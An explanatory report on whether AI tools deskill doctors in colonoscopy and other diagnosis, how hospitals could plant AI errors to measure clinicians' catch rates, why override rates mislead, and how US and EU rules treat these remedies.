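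A doctor can't correct an AI that misses a growth unless she can find the growth herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether regular use of AI weakens that ability. The 19 experienced doctors in the study worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect polyps, growths that can become bowel cancer. After the AI was introduced, the doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others.

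The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes that happened at the same time can be mistaken for effects of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, during the second period. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The mix of patients also changed. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result, but the reason for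 the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

The rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%. An unusually high rate tends to drop towards the average even if nothing has changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. They may have become less careful in general, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas. Following doctors at similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped separate these explanations.

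Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose skills they still need when working without the tool. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

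A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
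| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly before and after using AI, though a modest loss of skill remains possible. The trial lacked a group that never used AI, so the inexperienced doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

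Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors in that study were still using AI for other patients. If so, the fall may be due more to reduced attention than to lost ability. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six doctors.

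Practicing without AI on real patients can put those patients at a disadvantage. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps with AI, so patients examined on AI-free days could lose that benefit. Doctors can avoid this problem by practicing on simulations and old recordings.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airport security software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A hospital could similarly measure how often clinicians catch AI errors by planting errors in the AI's output and revealing them after the review.

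To test how well its clinicians catch AI errors, a hospital would start with old, anonymised cases that the AI got wrong and whose true diagnosis is known. It would slip these into the normal worklist under invented patient names, with the AI's wrong output attached. The system would record the clinician's decision, reveal the test, and delete the case before anyone could order treatment or send a report. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. The hospital should include both false alarms and missed disease, since clinicians may be good at catching only one of them. It should also include cases that the AI got right, to measure how often clinicians wrongly override it.

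If clinicians catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate *p* is 60%. The 95% margin of error for *n* errors is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.136

or 14 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 92 errors, and reducing it to five would take about 370. This assumes 50 different errors, not a few errors shown to many doctors.

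A test with 50 errors is large enough to reveal very poor review, but too small to compare two interfaces that perform similarly. If the catch rate rose from 60% to 72% after a redesign, with 50 errors tested each time, the margin of error on that 12-point improvement would be about 18 points.

A department that reads 200 scans a day could plant one error a day and have 50 results in ten working weeks. Planting many more each day would produce results faster but would make clinicians suspicious.

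Some planted cases should appear without the AI's output, because clinicians would get some of them wrong anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that same diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference could have been due to chance.

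Hospitals can't rely on staff to notice when the software gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only six of 48 participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. Three of the six had judged each case before seeing the system's advice and three hadn't, so judging cases first did not appear to help.

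### Why a low override rate proves little

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians reject the AI's advice, but the count combines good and bad overrides. Using the earlier symbols for the AI's error rate (*a*), the catch rate (*c*) and the wrongful override rate (*o*), the override rate is

*a·c* + (1 − *a*)*o*

Very different situations can produce the same total.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Override rate | Errors per 1,000 cases after review |
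|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 80 |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 116 |

These invented figures describe an excellent AI with a perfect reviewer, a mediocre AI with an inattentive reviewer, and a reviewer who overrides at random. The hospital would see a 2% override rate in all three cases.

A higher rejection rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The two differed in 499 cases, and clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104.

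### What the rules say about these remedies

US and EU rules leave most of these choices to makers and hospitals. The EU duties in the table are due to start in August 2028.

| Remedy | US rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges first | Permitted | Permitted |
| Forced pause | Permitted | Permitted |
| AI decides confident cases alone | Permitted if the FDA authorises that use, but not for mammograms | Permitted for some products, though radiation law may require a person to evaluate every X-ray |
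| Training about automation bias | Not required | Makers must enable awareness of it, and hospitals must assign trained staff |
| Protected time | The FDA considers how urgent a decision is, but not staff workload | Hospitals must support overseers, but no rule limits workload |
| Practice without AI | Not addressed | Not addressed, beyond a general duty to assign competent staff |
| Planted errors | Permitted, not required | Permitted, not required |
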